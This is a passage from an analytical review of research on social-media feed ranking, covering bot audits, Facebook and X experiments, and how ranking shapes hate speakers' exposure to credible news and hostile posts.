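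Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, rearrange the output of the platform's ranking system without changing the system itself. Their method balances moving credible posts towards the top, where readers are most likely to see them, against keeping each post close to its original place. It measures disruption by adding up how many places every post moves, so swapping the first and third posts counts as four. Because the method needs only the finished list, a browser extension could run it without X's cooperation.

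They tested the method on posts with Community Notes from 2021 to 2024, taking credibility scores from the notes and from a language model. Because they could not reproduce X's ranking, they ordered each sample feed of 50 posts by likes. The method came within 7 percent of the best possible balance between popularity and credibility, and within 4 percent for a reader who looks at about five posts.

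Those percentages compare one calculation with another, because no reader ever saw the rearranged feeds. People might scroll past the promoted posts or uninstall the extension. Hate speakers may also have too little credible news in their feeds for rearranging to help much. If a batch of 50 posts has one link to credible news, the method can move it to the top but can't add a second. Fixing a shortage would mean changing the earlier step in which the system gathers candidate posts, so that it draws more credible news from accounts the user does not follow.

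### How ranking changes what people post

All these simulations treat the supply of posts as fixed. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking changes the supply as well. Ranked feeds spread some messages further than others, people who post learn which ones, and the information available to everyone gradually shifts. This could happen even if short experiments find that ranked feeds barely change anyone's opinions.

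Suppose an account posts ten newspaper links and ten taunts a week, and its owner notices that the taunts get four times as many views. A few months later, the account posts five links and fifteen taunts a week. Its followers can now see only half as many credible links from it, although they follow the same accounts as before and may not share the owner's taste for taunts. If hate speakers tend to follow accounts whose audiences respond strongly to taunts, they will lose more credible links than other users.

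The argument could explain part of the shortage Kim and colleagues found, even if ranking treats hate speakers' own feeds the same as other users' feeds. It also fits Marie and Petersen's finding that people adjust what they share to win their followers' approval. But followers' approval can shape posts without any ranking, and Clementson's commentary proposes a mechanism without measuring its size. Testing it would require data on what the same accounts posted before and after a platform changed its ranking.

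The most common way to measure a feed's effect is to compare the ranked feed with a chronological feed from the same accounts. This comparison misses any effect that ranking has on what those accounts post. If ranking has discouraged an account from sharing newspaper links, for example, the links will be missing from both feeds.

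## Tests with automated accounts

Source code shows how a feed could treat two people differently, but researchers need an account to see what the feed contains. They use audit accounts, or sock puppets, which are automated accounts that record what a platform shows them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes the usual steps. Researchers choose a question, write scenarios describing a type of user and their behavior, have programs or people act out the scenarios, and save what the platform shows.

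Researchers use automated accounts because they can control what each account does. If two accounts follow the same people but like different posts, a lasting difference between their feeds must come from the likes or from chance. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) add in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* that no human activity confounds the result, so it shows what the recommender does by default. They also report a common objection, related to the amplification paradox, that a test which ignores how people choose content can't show amplification by the software.

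Recording a feed can also change it. TikTok plays a video as soon as it loads, and the platform may treat the playback as a sign of interest. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), 25 accounts avoided this after training by requesting recommendations, saving the identifiers of the first ten videos and ending the session before anything played.

### Random behaviour on Twitter

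In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021), Chen, Pacheco and colleagues ran 15 automated accounts on Twitter from July to December 2019. Menczer, who later worked on the hate speaker study, was a co-author. They divided the accounts into five groups of three, and each group began by following a different news outlet: *The Nation* (left), the *Washington Post* (centre-left), *USA Today* (centre), the *Wall Street Journal* (centre-right) or *Breitbart News* (right). Each account then followed ten more, picked at random from the outlet's followers and the accounts the outlet followed.

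After that, a program acted 20 to 30 times a day. Each time, it randomly selected an action (retweeting, liking, replying or following someone new) and a target. It could not interpret the content of posts, so differences between the groups had to come from the starting outlet and from what Twitter and its users did next.

Almost 15 percent of the links in the timelines of accounts that started by following *Breitbart* led to low-credibility sources, significantly more than in any other group, even though *Breitbart* itself was not counted as one. These accounts also ended up in dense networks that mostly shared right-leaning material, while the accounts that started on the left drifted towards the centre. Chance follows could also affect an account's political direction, as when one centre-right account moved left after it happened to follow CNN.

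Chen and colleagues attributed these outcomes to the network. To check whether the platform contributed, they compared the political slant of each timeline with the slant of what the followed accounts had posted, and found no strong or consistent difference. However, the timelines came from Twitter's data interface, which did not provide the ranked feed, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about ranking, which they acknowledge they could not evaluate.

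The experiment shows that an account can end up with many low-credibility links without any preference for them. The figure of almost 15 percent is about twice the median hate speaker's 7.3 percent, although the two studies used different lists of sources. But the right-leaning accounts also had more low-credibility links in absolute numbers, whereas the hate speakers mainly had fewer credible ones. *Breitbart* was also the only right-wing starting point, so the result may reflect that outlet's followers more than the right in general.

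### One set of accounts, two feeds

Duskin and colleagues recorded the ranked feed using 18 of the 20 accounts from their "Who to Follow" audit. They dropped the other two because Twitter's restrictions had left gaps in the data. Five of the 18 followed mostly left-leaning accounts, five followed mostly right-leaning ones, and eight had mixed networks, which the researchers call neutral.

Each account logged in twice a day from 2 to 25 November 2022, around the American midterm elections. It saved the first 50 tweets of its ranked feed and the first 50 of its chronological feed. Together, the accounts collected 90,544 tweets. Duskin and colleagues then marked links to sites on a list of unreliable sources and tweets about any of 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated election rumours.

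| Network | Feed | Low-quality links, as a share of tweets | Low-quality links, as a share of all links | Sessions with at least one rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | Chronological | 0.7% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Left-leaning | Ranked | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.4% |
| Neutral | Chronological | 2.5% | 11.0% | 2.6% |
| Neutral | Ranked | 1.3% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Right-leaning | Chronological | 5.8% | 31.5% | 14.2% |
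| Right-leaning | Ranked | 0.7% | 29.3% | 28.3% |

For right-leaning accounts, ranking cut the share of tweets with low-quality links by almost 90%, barely changed the share of links that were low-quality, and doubled the share of sessions with a rumour. Both Twitter and a critic could therefore have cited accurate figures to support their case.

The first two columns differ because ranking removed links of every kind. The right-leaning accounts' chronological feeds contained 708 low-quality links and 1,686 others. Their ranked feeds had slightly more tweets but only 84 low-quality links and 186 others. Both kinds fell by almost 90 percent, so the low-quality share stayed about the same.

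In the other two groups, ranking removed a smaller proportion of low-quality links than of other links. For left-leaning accounts, low-quality links fell from 89 to 14 (84 percent) and other links from 2,323 to 143 (94 percent), which more than doubled the low-quality share. For neutral accounts, low-quality links fell by half and other links by more than three quarters. The rise in share was statistically significant in both groups, though the share for left-leaning accounts after ranking is based on only 14 low-quality links.

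Rumours followed a different pattern because a tweet can spread one without a link. One tweet in the data, for example, doubted that Nevada could have elected a Republican governor and a Democratic senator at the same election. For right-leaning accounts, the number of sessions with a rumour rose from 34 to 68 out of 240. The smaller changes for the other accounts were not significant. Duskin and colleagues marked tweets by topic without judging each one, so some of those tweets may have disputed the rumour.

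Whether ranking narrows or widens the gap between groups also depends on the measure. In the chronological feeds, the low-quality share of links was 27.7 percentage points higher for right-leaning accounts than for left-leaning ones. Ranking narrowed this gap to 20.3 points, but widened the gap for rumours from 11.7 points to 27.9. An audit of hate speakers' feeds could similarly find that ranking narrows the gap on one measure and widens it on another.

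The loss of links can worsen the shortage of credible news even if it affects all users equally. If ranking removes nine tenths of everyone's credible links, the relative gap between hate speakers and other users stays the same, but someone who could have seen ten such links will see one. The 1,686 other links were not all to news sites, however, so the loss of credible news may have been larger or smaller.

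For left-leaning accounts, ranking moved the average author 0.12 to the right on a political scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The difference between a left-leaning and a right-leaning network was much larger, at 1.54.

This comparison favours the network as an explanation because the accounts were passive. Duskin and colleagues kept them passive to isolate the effect of follows and to avoid spreading misleading posts during an election. They also note that most Twitter users post very little. But engagement ranking relies on reactions, and people who post hate may react very differently from other people, so the audit left out the process most likely to give them a different feed.

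### Copying real viewers on YouTube

A passive account reveals little about how a recommender treats someone with strong tastes, and a random one has no tastes. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, solved this by having accounts copy real people. Their method has five steps:

1. Take the desktop browsing records of a real person and select 120 YouTube videos that the person watched in a row.
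2. Have four logged-in accounts watch the first 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them.
3. Let one account, the control, continue with the 60 videos that the person watched next.
4. Let the other three follow rules instead. One always plays the first video in the sidebar, another picks at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the last picks at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
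5. Compare how partisan the four accounts' last 60 videos were.

The difference is what Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the user's preference:

preference = partisanship of the control's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

A positive number means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied to someone with the same history who only followed its suggestions. A negative number would mean that following the suggestions would have led to more partisan videos than the person chose.

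The browsing records came from a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Only about 1 percent of the histories were dominated by far-right channels, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues over-sampled them, using 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones. They ran each comparison two or three times because YouTube gives different recommendations even to accounts with identical histories.

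The preference was positive under all three rules, with baseline estimates of 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the first sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video. Videos typically differ from the average by 0.08 on this scale. The preference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first 60. Heavy viewers of far-right channels would therefore have watched more moderate videos if they had followed YouTube's recommendations. Runs of two to four far-right videos in quick succession did not cause a disproportionate change in the recommendations.

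A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the accounts had watched 120 far-right videos first, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

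Of the designs in this section, this one best separates the user from the recommender, because it holds the viewing history constant and compares the recommender's choices with a real person's. But the separation is incomplete, because recommendations had already influenced what the real people watched. Suppose YouTube offers someone ten videos, one of them extreme, and the person always clicks the extreme one. The control will watch only extreme videos, an account that picks at random will watch one in ten, and under the formula, the whole difference will count as preference. The person might never have found those videos without the recommendations, though. The experiment shows what would happen if people accepted YouTube's suggestions passively, not what would happen if YouTube made none.

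This also explains how the result can be consistent with the earlier survey of resentful viewers, in which extremist videos often came with recommendations for more of them. A recommender can suggest a lot of extreme material and still suggest less than the viewers who most want it would choose.

The result applies to YouTube after its changes in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed several months of viewing into two or three days and scored whole channels for partisanship. They did not measure hate or credibility, and a far-right channel may be neither hateful nor inaccurate.

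### Tests for hateful recommendations

Campaign groups and journalists have tested directly whether platforms recommend hateful content, mostly with accounts they operated by hand. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran one of the larger tests with the Tech Transparency Project, a research group. For *From Bad to Worse* (2023), researchers invented two men and two women aged 32 and two 14-year-olds, and gave each of them accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube.

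All six searched for the same 50 terms. These included conspiracy theories ("Flat Earth"), common targets of such theories (George Soros), an antisemitic code phrase ("The JQ", for "the Jewish question") and harmless video games. On Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, each then followed about three accounts or pages per term. Over the next 30 days, one of each pair also followed or liked what the platform recommended, while the other only recorded it.

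Facebook, Instagram and Twitter recommended antisemitic accounts or pages to the test users, and those who accepted recommendations received more of them. Instagram suggested one self-described National Socialist account 15 times to the 14-year-old test user who accepted recommendations. The four adult test users received none of the most extreme suggestions, although two of them had behaved in the same way. ADL accepts that the sample is too small to show that Instagram sends worse material to teenagers. With only one account of each type, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

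YouTube recommended nothing antisemitic, and ADL concluded that other platforms could do the same. The comparison isn't quite fair, because on YouTube the researchers sorted the search results by popularity and watched the most viewed videos, which led to Katy Perry and Eminem. On the other platforms, they followed accounts that could have as few as 100 followers.

The test included no accounts that searched only for harmless things. Even the accounts that ADL calls controls had searched for Soros and "The JQ". The test can show that accepting recommendations brings more similar material, but not how much antisemitic material an ordinary new user would receive. On three of the platforms, it recorded suggested accounts and pages, which affect whom people follow, rather than the ranking of posts in a feed. A companion study by ADL (2023) examined search tools that completed hateful phrases,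 which is even less directly related to ranking.

More recent tests have focused on Instagram. In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a group that studies antisemitism, described one such test in *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*. Using a new account that followed only Instagram's official account, testers searched for "synagogue" and played several of the results, starting with an AI-generated clip of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. Within an hour, almost the whole feed was antisemitic.

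The testers' own viewing contributed to this. *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a passage of the guide that says the feed changed after less than an hour of watching "a series of antisemitic Reels" (short videos). Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the technology news site Futurism, got similar search results from a decoy account. Meta, which owns Instagram, replied that the guide contained inaccuracies, that the company's protections against antisemitism remained in place, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had not changed since 2025.

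That last point is consistent with the test, since an average of 0.1 percent could mean that one account in a thousand has a feed full of hatred and the rest have none. The Nexus Project also blames the feed on Meta's decision in January 2025 to loosen moderation, but a test run only in 2026 cannot establish that. ADL had already found Instagram recommending antisemitic accounts two years before the change.

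Harrison Dupré (2026) then ran a fuller test, described in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*. The reporter opened a new account and searched for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism". The first results mixed travel videos and celebrations of Jewish culture with hateful memes. Harrison Dupré tapped on some of the hateful posts and scrolled through accounts that shared them, without liking or following anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Misogyny, Islamophobia and racial pseudoscience soon followed.

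Meta answered that opening an account to engage with particular content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". The objection has some merit, because a new account has no history and a few taps can make up most of the data Instagram has on it. Someone who has viewed football and recipes for five years would probably see a slower change. The account also followed nobody, so its feed consisted entirely of recommendations and had no chronological version for comparison.

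Still, the test is more relevant to people who post hate than Meta's reply suggests, since they may well linger on hostile posts. It indicates that Instagram can respond quickly to that interest. It is unknown whether Instagram responds more strongly to hostility than to other interests, because nobody ran a comparison account that made the same searches but tapped on the travel videos.

Researchers at the Combat Antisemitism Movement tried to avoid steering the feed with searches. Their accounts engaged only with mainstream self-improvement content, but antisemitic posts still appeared within days, according to JNS's *Instagram algorithm steers users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog says*. J-Wire's *Instagram algorithm pushes users toward antisemitic content within days, watchdog warns* adds that accounts with different interests received similar posts and occasionally identical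 videos. If so, some of this material may have spread because it was popular with many kinds of viewer, and personalisation may explain less of its spread.

Counts without totals are harder to interpret. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Engineered Exposure* (2026) documents 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram recommended over 96 hours. That would be half the feed if the researchers scrolled through 200 posts, but only 0.5% if they scrolled through 20,000.

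### Better imitations and their limits

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), a newer audit of TikTok's mobile app, addressed some of these problems by introducing a way to clone accounts, so that several copies share the same early history. If the Instagram test used this method, one copy could tap on hateful posts, another on travel videos, and a third on nothing. Comparing copies that behave the same way would show how much feeds differ by chance.

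Choosing what an account should like is more difficult. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used a language model to predict, from each video's description and transcript, whether a user with a given opinion would engage with it. This is more realistic than choosing at random, but the account then behaves as the model predicts such a person would. If real hate speakers mostly watch football and rarely post slurs, an account that constantly seeks out hostile videos will overstate how much hostile content they receive.

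Platforms may also treat audit accounts differently from real people's accounts. The same TikTok audit used home internet connections in the United States and tested its accounts against bot detectors before starting. Even an undetected account lacks the years of activity, on the platform and on other websites, that shape a real person's recommendations.

Ethical concerns also limit how closely automated accounts can imitate hate speakers. Chen and colleagues ran only 15 accounts, partly because random retweets could spread misinformation to real people. An account that fully imitated a hate speaker would have to post slurs, and none of the audit accounts described here was designed to do that. Letting an account watch or follow hateful material does less harm, but researchers have to guess how much a history of posting hate would have changed its feed.

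## Records and experiments from real users' feeds

Researchers who study real people's feeds do not have to guess how an audit account should behave. Platforms hold complete records of what they show users, and Facebook's staff used the company's records for an early study. Outside researchers have to work with a platform or ask volunteers to share what they see.

### What friends shared, Facebook showed and people clicked

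*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) traced 226,000 news stories between July 2014 and January 2015 and studied 10.1 million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. It scored each story by the politics of the people who shared it, so a story shared mainly by conservatives was "cross-cutting" for a liberal.

| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
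|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of news if it came from random users | About 45% | About 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of the news that friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Ranking: how much less likely a cross-cutting story was to appear than an agreeable one | 8% | 5% |
| Clicking: how much less likely people were to click a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one | 6% | 17% |

Friendships lowered the share of cross-cutting stories in liberals' news by about 21 percentage points and in conservatives' by about 5. Ranking had a much smaller effect. The reductions in the table, applied to the news that friends shared, come to roughly 1.5 points for liberals and 1 point for conservatives. For both groups combined, Facebook (2015) reported that cross-cutting stories made up 29.5 percent of the news friends shared, 28.9 percent of the news people saw and 24.9 percent of the news they clicked.

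Bakshy and colleagues, who all worked for Facebook, concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. But for liberals, ranking reduced cross-cutting news slightly more than their own clicks did, so the conclusion depends on counting friendships as a choice. In a later essay, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing, a co-author, accepted that the conclusion had left out the influence of Facebook's friend recommendations.

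The amount of news also drops sharply, which the percentages don't show. Friends' shares created about 3.8 billion chances to see a news story, but the stories appeared on screen only 903 million times, or 24 percent. Some of the rest ranked too low for anyone to reach, and others might have gone unseen in any order because people stopped scrolling. A feed can therefore lose most of its news while the political mix hardly changes. This matters for hate speakers, who get too few credible links rather than too many bad ones.

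González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the comparison with data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Their segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same news and 1 if they see entirely different news. Segregation was already high in the news available to users, higher in what Facebook showed them, and highest in what they engaged with. Most stories that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation circulated in a part of Facebook's news audience that was almost entirely conservative, and liberals had no equivalent.

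Messing disputed the finding about ranking in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). Segregation rose after ranking when González-Bailón and colleagues measured it by website, but did not rise meaningfully overall when they measured it by article. Suppose conservatives all watch one YouTube video and liberals all watch another. The segregation index is 0 by website, because both groups used YouTube, and 1 by article, because they watched different videos. If Facebook gives a lower rank to links to sites that both groups use, such as YouTube, segregation by website will rise even if segregation by article does not.

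González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average combines opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in posts by friends and by pages (the public profiles of organisations and public figures), but greatly reduced it in posts from Facebook groups. They also found an increase among the users most interested in politics. Messing considers these increases small.

The dispute matters for any study of hate speakers because NewsGuard also rates whole sites rather than individual articles. Ranking could change the share of links to low-credibility sites without changing the share of false articles.

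### The 2020 election experiments

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues tested what people would see under a different ranking system, which comparing available posts with displayed posts does not show. With Meta's cooperation, they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020, while others kept the ranked feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook.

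People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. Facebook's ranking therefore seems to have reduced untrustworthy content while increasing hostile content. An audit that combined hate and low credibility in one score might find no change.

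The share of untrustworthy content in the feed was 40.9 percent lower with ranking than without it. But Guess and colleagues defined untrustworthy content by reports against the posting account, whereas Kim and colleagues used ratings of news sites. The two definitions could classify the same post differently, for example when an account with few reports against it links to a low-rated site.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) randomly selected part of a sample of 23,377 users and cut the content they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. These users then saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. Like-minded sources had therefore contributed some of the hostile language in their feeds, as one would expect if homophily contributes to it.

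Neither experiment detected an effect on political attitudes. That does little to rule out less credible news as a cause of hate speech, because both experiments measured the attitudes of users in general over about three months, while a hate speaker may have had the same contacts for years.

### The emergency changes at Facebook

Facebook's ranking system changed during the experiments. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, many intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argued that these changes altered the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one. Readers could then wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking reduced misinformation.

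Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counted views of news from more than a thousand sources. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, the share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent. They found similar results with two different sets of site ratings, one of them NewsGuard's.

The emergency changes seem to explain only part of the 40.9 percent reduction. If the untrustworthy share of the chronological feed is set at 100, the ranked feed's share is 59. If these changes lowered the ranked share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them. But views of untrustworthy content were lower for only 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which suggests a figure nearer 68. By this estimate, ordinary ranking would still have reduced untrustworthy content by a fifth to a third.

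The estimate is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues add that election misinformation may have surged just as Meta made the changes. In that case, the changes had a larger effect than the 24 percent suggests, and ordinary ranking had a smaller one.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but they did not report the emergency changes. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications from the Meta collaboration explicitly mentioned these changes. It also argues that other researchers cannot properly check findings that depend on a company's own classifiers.

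*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) points out that even researchers who work with Meta may not know when or how it changes its ranking. The experiments also describe an earlier version of Facebook. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that later changes made news less visible on the site.

### Hostile posts that users did not prefer

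Several teams have studied X without the company's help. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter. They collected the first ten tweets that each person's ranked feed would have shown and the first ten from a chronological feed, mixed them together, and asked the person about each one. Some people took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

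| Measure | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political tweets that expressed anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 38% | 46% |
| Political tweets from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 11% | 16% |

People felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets. They wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations), though across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranked feed (by 0.06 standard deviations). Engagement ranking thus promoted political posts that held people's attention but weren't ones they particularly wanted.

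Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on what people say they want. From roughly twenty tweets per person, they chose the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Readers saw fewer attacks on their own side but about as many on their opponents.

A feed ranked by what users say they want could be worse for a hate speaker. Someone who enjoys attacks on Muslims might ask for more of them and reject posts that defend Muslims. This is an extrapolation, because Milli and colleagues studied hostility between political camps. They also had only twenty tweets per session to choose from, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, divisive content fell sharply, people were just as satisfied, and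 the feed did not become more one-sided.

### Posts that clash with a user's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared posts with people's personal values instead of their party. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, then scored the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which comes from accounts the person follows, and in the ranked "For You" feed.

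The ranked feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to users engaging more with posts they disagree with, and to the ranking system treating an angry reply as a sign of interest.

These results contradict the simple form of the filter bubble theory, in which personalisation shows people more of what they agree with and hides the rest. In Milli and colleagues' data, ranking raised the share of political tweets from the other side by five percentage points and the share from the reader's own side by only two. Tweets from the reader's own side outnumbered those from the other side by more than four to one in the chronological feed and by about three to one in the ranked feed.

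Personalisation may still narrow a feed in other ways. If angry posts replace calm ones and arguments replace news reports, users get a smaller range of information even though more of it comes from their opponents. They may also see mostly their opponents' worst posts.

Ranking could therefore increase or reduce the credible news in a hate speaker's feed. Furious replies to newspaper reports about refugees might bring a user more credible news, while replies to friends' slurs might bring more slurs. It is unknown which kind of reply is more common among hate speakers.

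Some of the mismatch with users' values may arise simply because the "For You" feed adds posts by strangers. People choose the accounts in the "Following" feed, so those posts should fit their values fairly well, and posts by even randomly chosen strangers would probably fit less well. Comparing the "For You" feed with random posts by strangers would show how much of the mismatch comes from engagement ranking itself.

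### Seven weeks with or without X's ranked feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative experiment on X for understanding why hate speakers see less credible news, because it measured both the news in people's feeds and changes in whom they followed. In July 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to keep that setting for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

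Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. Random assignment to one of the two feeds therefore created two experiments. One compared chronological-feed users who switched to ranking with those who didn't, and the other compared ranked-feed users who turned ranking off with those who kept it. About 85 percent of participants said they kept their assigned setting always or most of the time.

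Gauthier and colleagues also offered to pay participants who installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both versions of their feed. At the start, 784 people ran it, and 599 did at the end. The language model Llama 3 classified more than 268,000 posts from each version.

| Kind of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Liberal news outlets | 8.5% | 3.7% |
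| Conservative news outlets | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts of any kind | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal posts of any kind | 32.0% | 33.0% |

At these rates, a person would have to scroll through about 236 ranked posts to see as many posts by news outlets as in 100 chronological ones. Ranking cut posts from liberal, conservative and other outlets by 56 to 59 percent. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News outlets' posts may have appeared less often in the ranked feed because they attract fewer reactions, which X's scoring formula rewards.

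In relative terms, the loss of news is about twice as large as hate speakers' shortfall in news links, which is roughly 29 percent compared with other users. But if all users lost news equally, that gap would not change. Gauthier and colleagues also did not rate the outlets for credibility. On Twitter, passive audit accounts that followed mostly right-leaning accounts lost low-quality and other links in similar proportions. If the same happened here, people lost a lot of credible news, but the low-credibility share did not rise.

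Ranking raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and independents, so it did not simply give each party more of its own politics. The share rose from 5.4 percent in the chronological feed to 9.3 percent in the ranked one among Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent among Republicans and independents. Political activists were an exception, because ranking promoted posts by activists from the user's own side more strongly for both groups.

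#### Whom people followed afterwards

After the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among the 556 who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who did not switch (p = 0.025). Those who switched were also more likely to follow political activists, and conservative activists accounted for that entire increase.

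Comparing chronological feeds can show whether these follows mattered, because ranking has no direct effect there. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher, or 60 percent in relative terms, for people who had switched to ranking than for people who had not. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

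Switching the ranked feed off did not reverse the effect. People who moved from the ranked to the chronological feed followed conservative and activist accounts about as often as people who kept ranking. Gauthier and colleagues infer that users keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. The inference is reasonable, but it combines evidence from different people, because nobody in the experiment had ranking switched on and then off again.

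Political opinions followed the same pattern. Switching ranking on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, mostly among Republicans and independents. It did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these.

The supply of news was easier to restore. People who switched to the chronological feed saw more posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets than people who kept the ranked feed. A platform could probably restore credible news fairly quickly by switching people to a chronological feed, if they already follow accounts that post it.

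People who chose the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and obtained similar results, but they could not rule out unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. X may also have changed its ranking during the seven weeks without telling anyone.

### Past ranking in the list of followed accounts

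The list of accounts a person follows reflects past ranking as well as homophily. Suppose two people each follow 100 accounts, 10 of them hostile to Muslims. One uses a ranked feed that often shows posts by hostile strangers, and follows 10 of those strangers over the next year. Of the 110 accounts that person now follows, 20 are hostile, or 18 percent, compared with 10 percent for the other person. A researcher who saw only the final lists might attribute the whole difference to a preference for hostile company.

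Preference still plays a part in this example, because the person chose to follow the strangers whom the ranked feed supplied.

This affects how to interpret Kim and colleagues' study of hate speakers. Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, and many of the hateful tweets date from 2019. The people who posted them could have used the ranked feed for three years by then, and for longer by the time Kim and colleagues collected the lists. The gap in potential exposure may therefore partly reflect ranking's past influence.

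There is no direct evidence that ranking caused the shortage of credible news in this way. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching ranking on had almost no effect on the share of news outlets among the accounts people followed (−0.004 standard deviations, p = 0.96). That comparison included only 556 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest change. New activist contacts might also post fewer credible links than the accounts people followed before, but the experiment did not test this.

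The same problem affects the chronological feed as a baseline. If ranking led someone to follow 50 activists last year, those activists' posts will appear in both feeds today, so comparing the feeds measures only what ranking adds now. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why switching off the ranked feed had no political effect in the Facebook and Instagram experiment.

### Reranking hostile posts

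Researchers can also change only the order of posts, without changing which accounts people follow. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, a 2024 paper by Piccardi and colleagues, describes such an experiment on X. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents, and the extension showed people either fewer or more of them.

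People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The researchers compared the size of the change to the usual shift in Americans' feelings over about three years. People with less hostile feeds also spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

The experiment supports a causal link from hostile posts to hostile feelings. The chronological feed may have shown no such effect because it changes many things at once, some of which may cancel out, whereas this experiment changed only one kind of content. It did not test whether more credible news reduces hostility, or whether people with warmer feelings post less hate.

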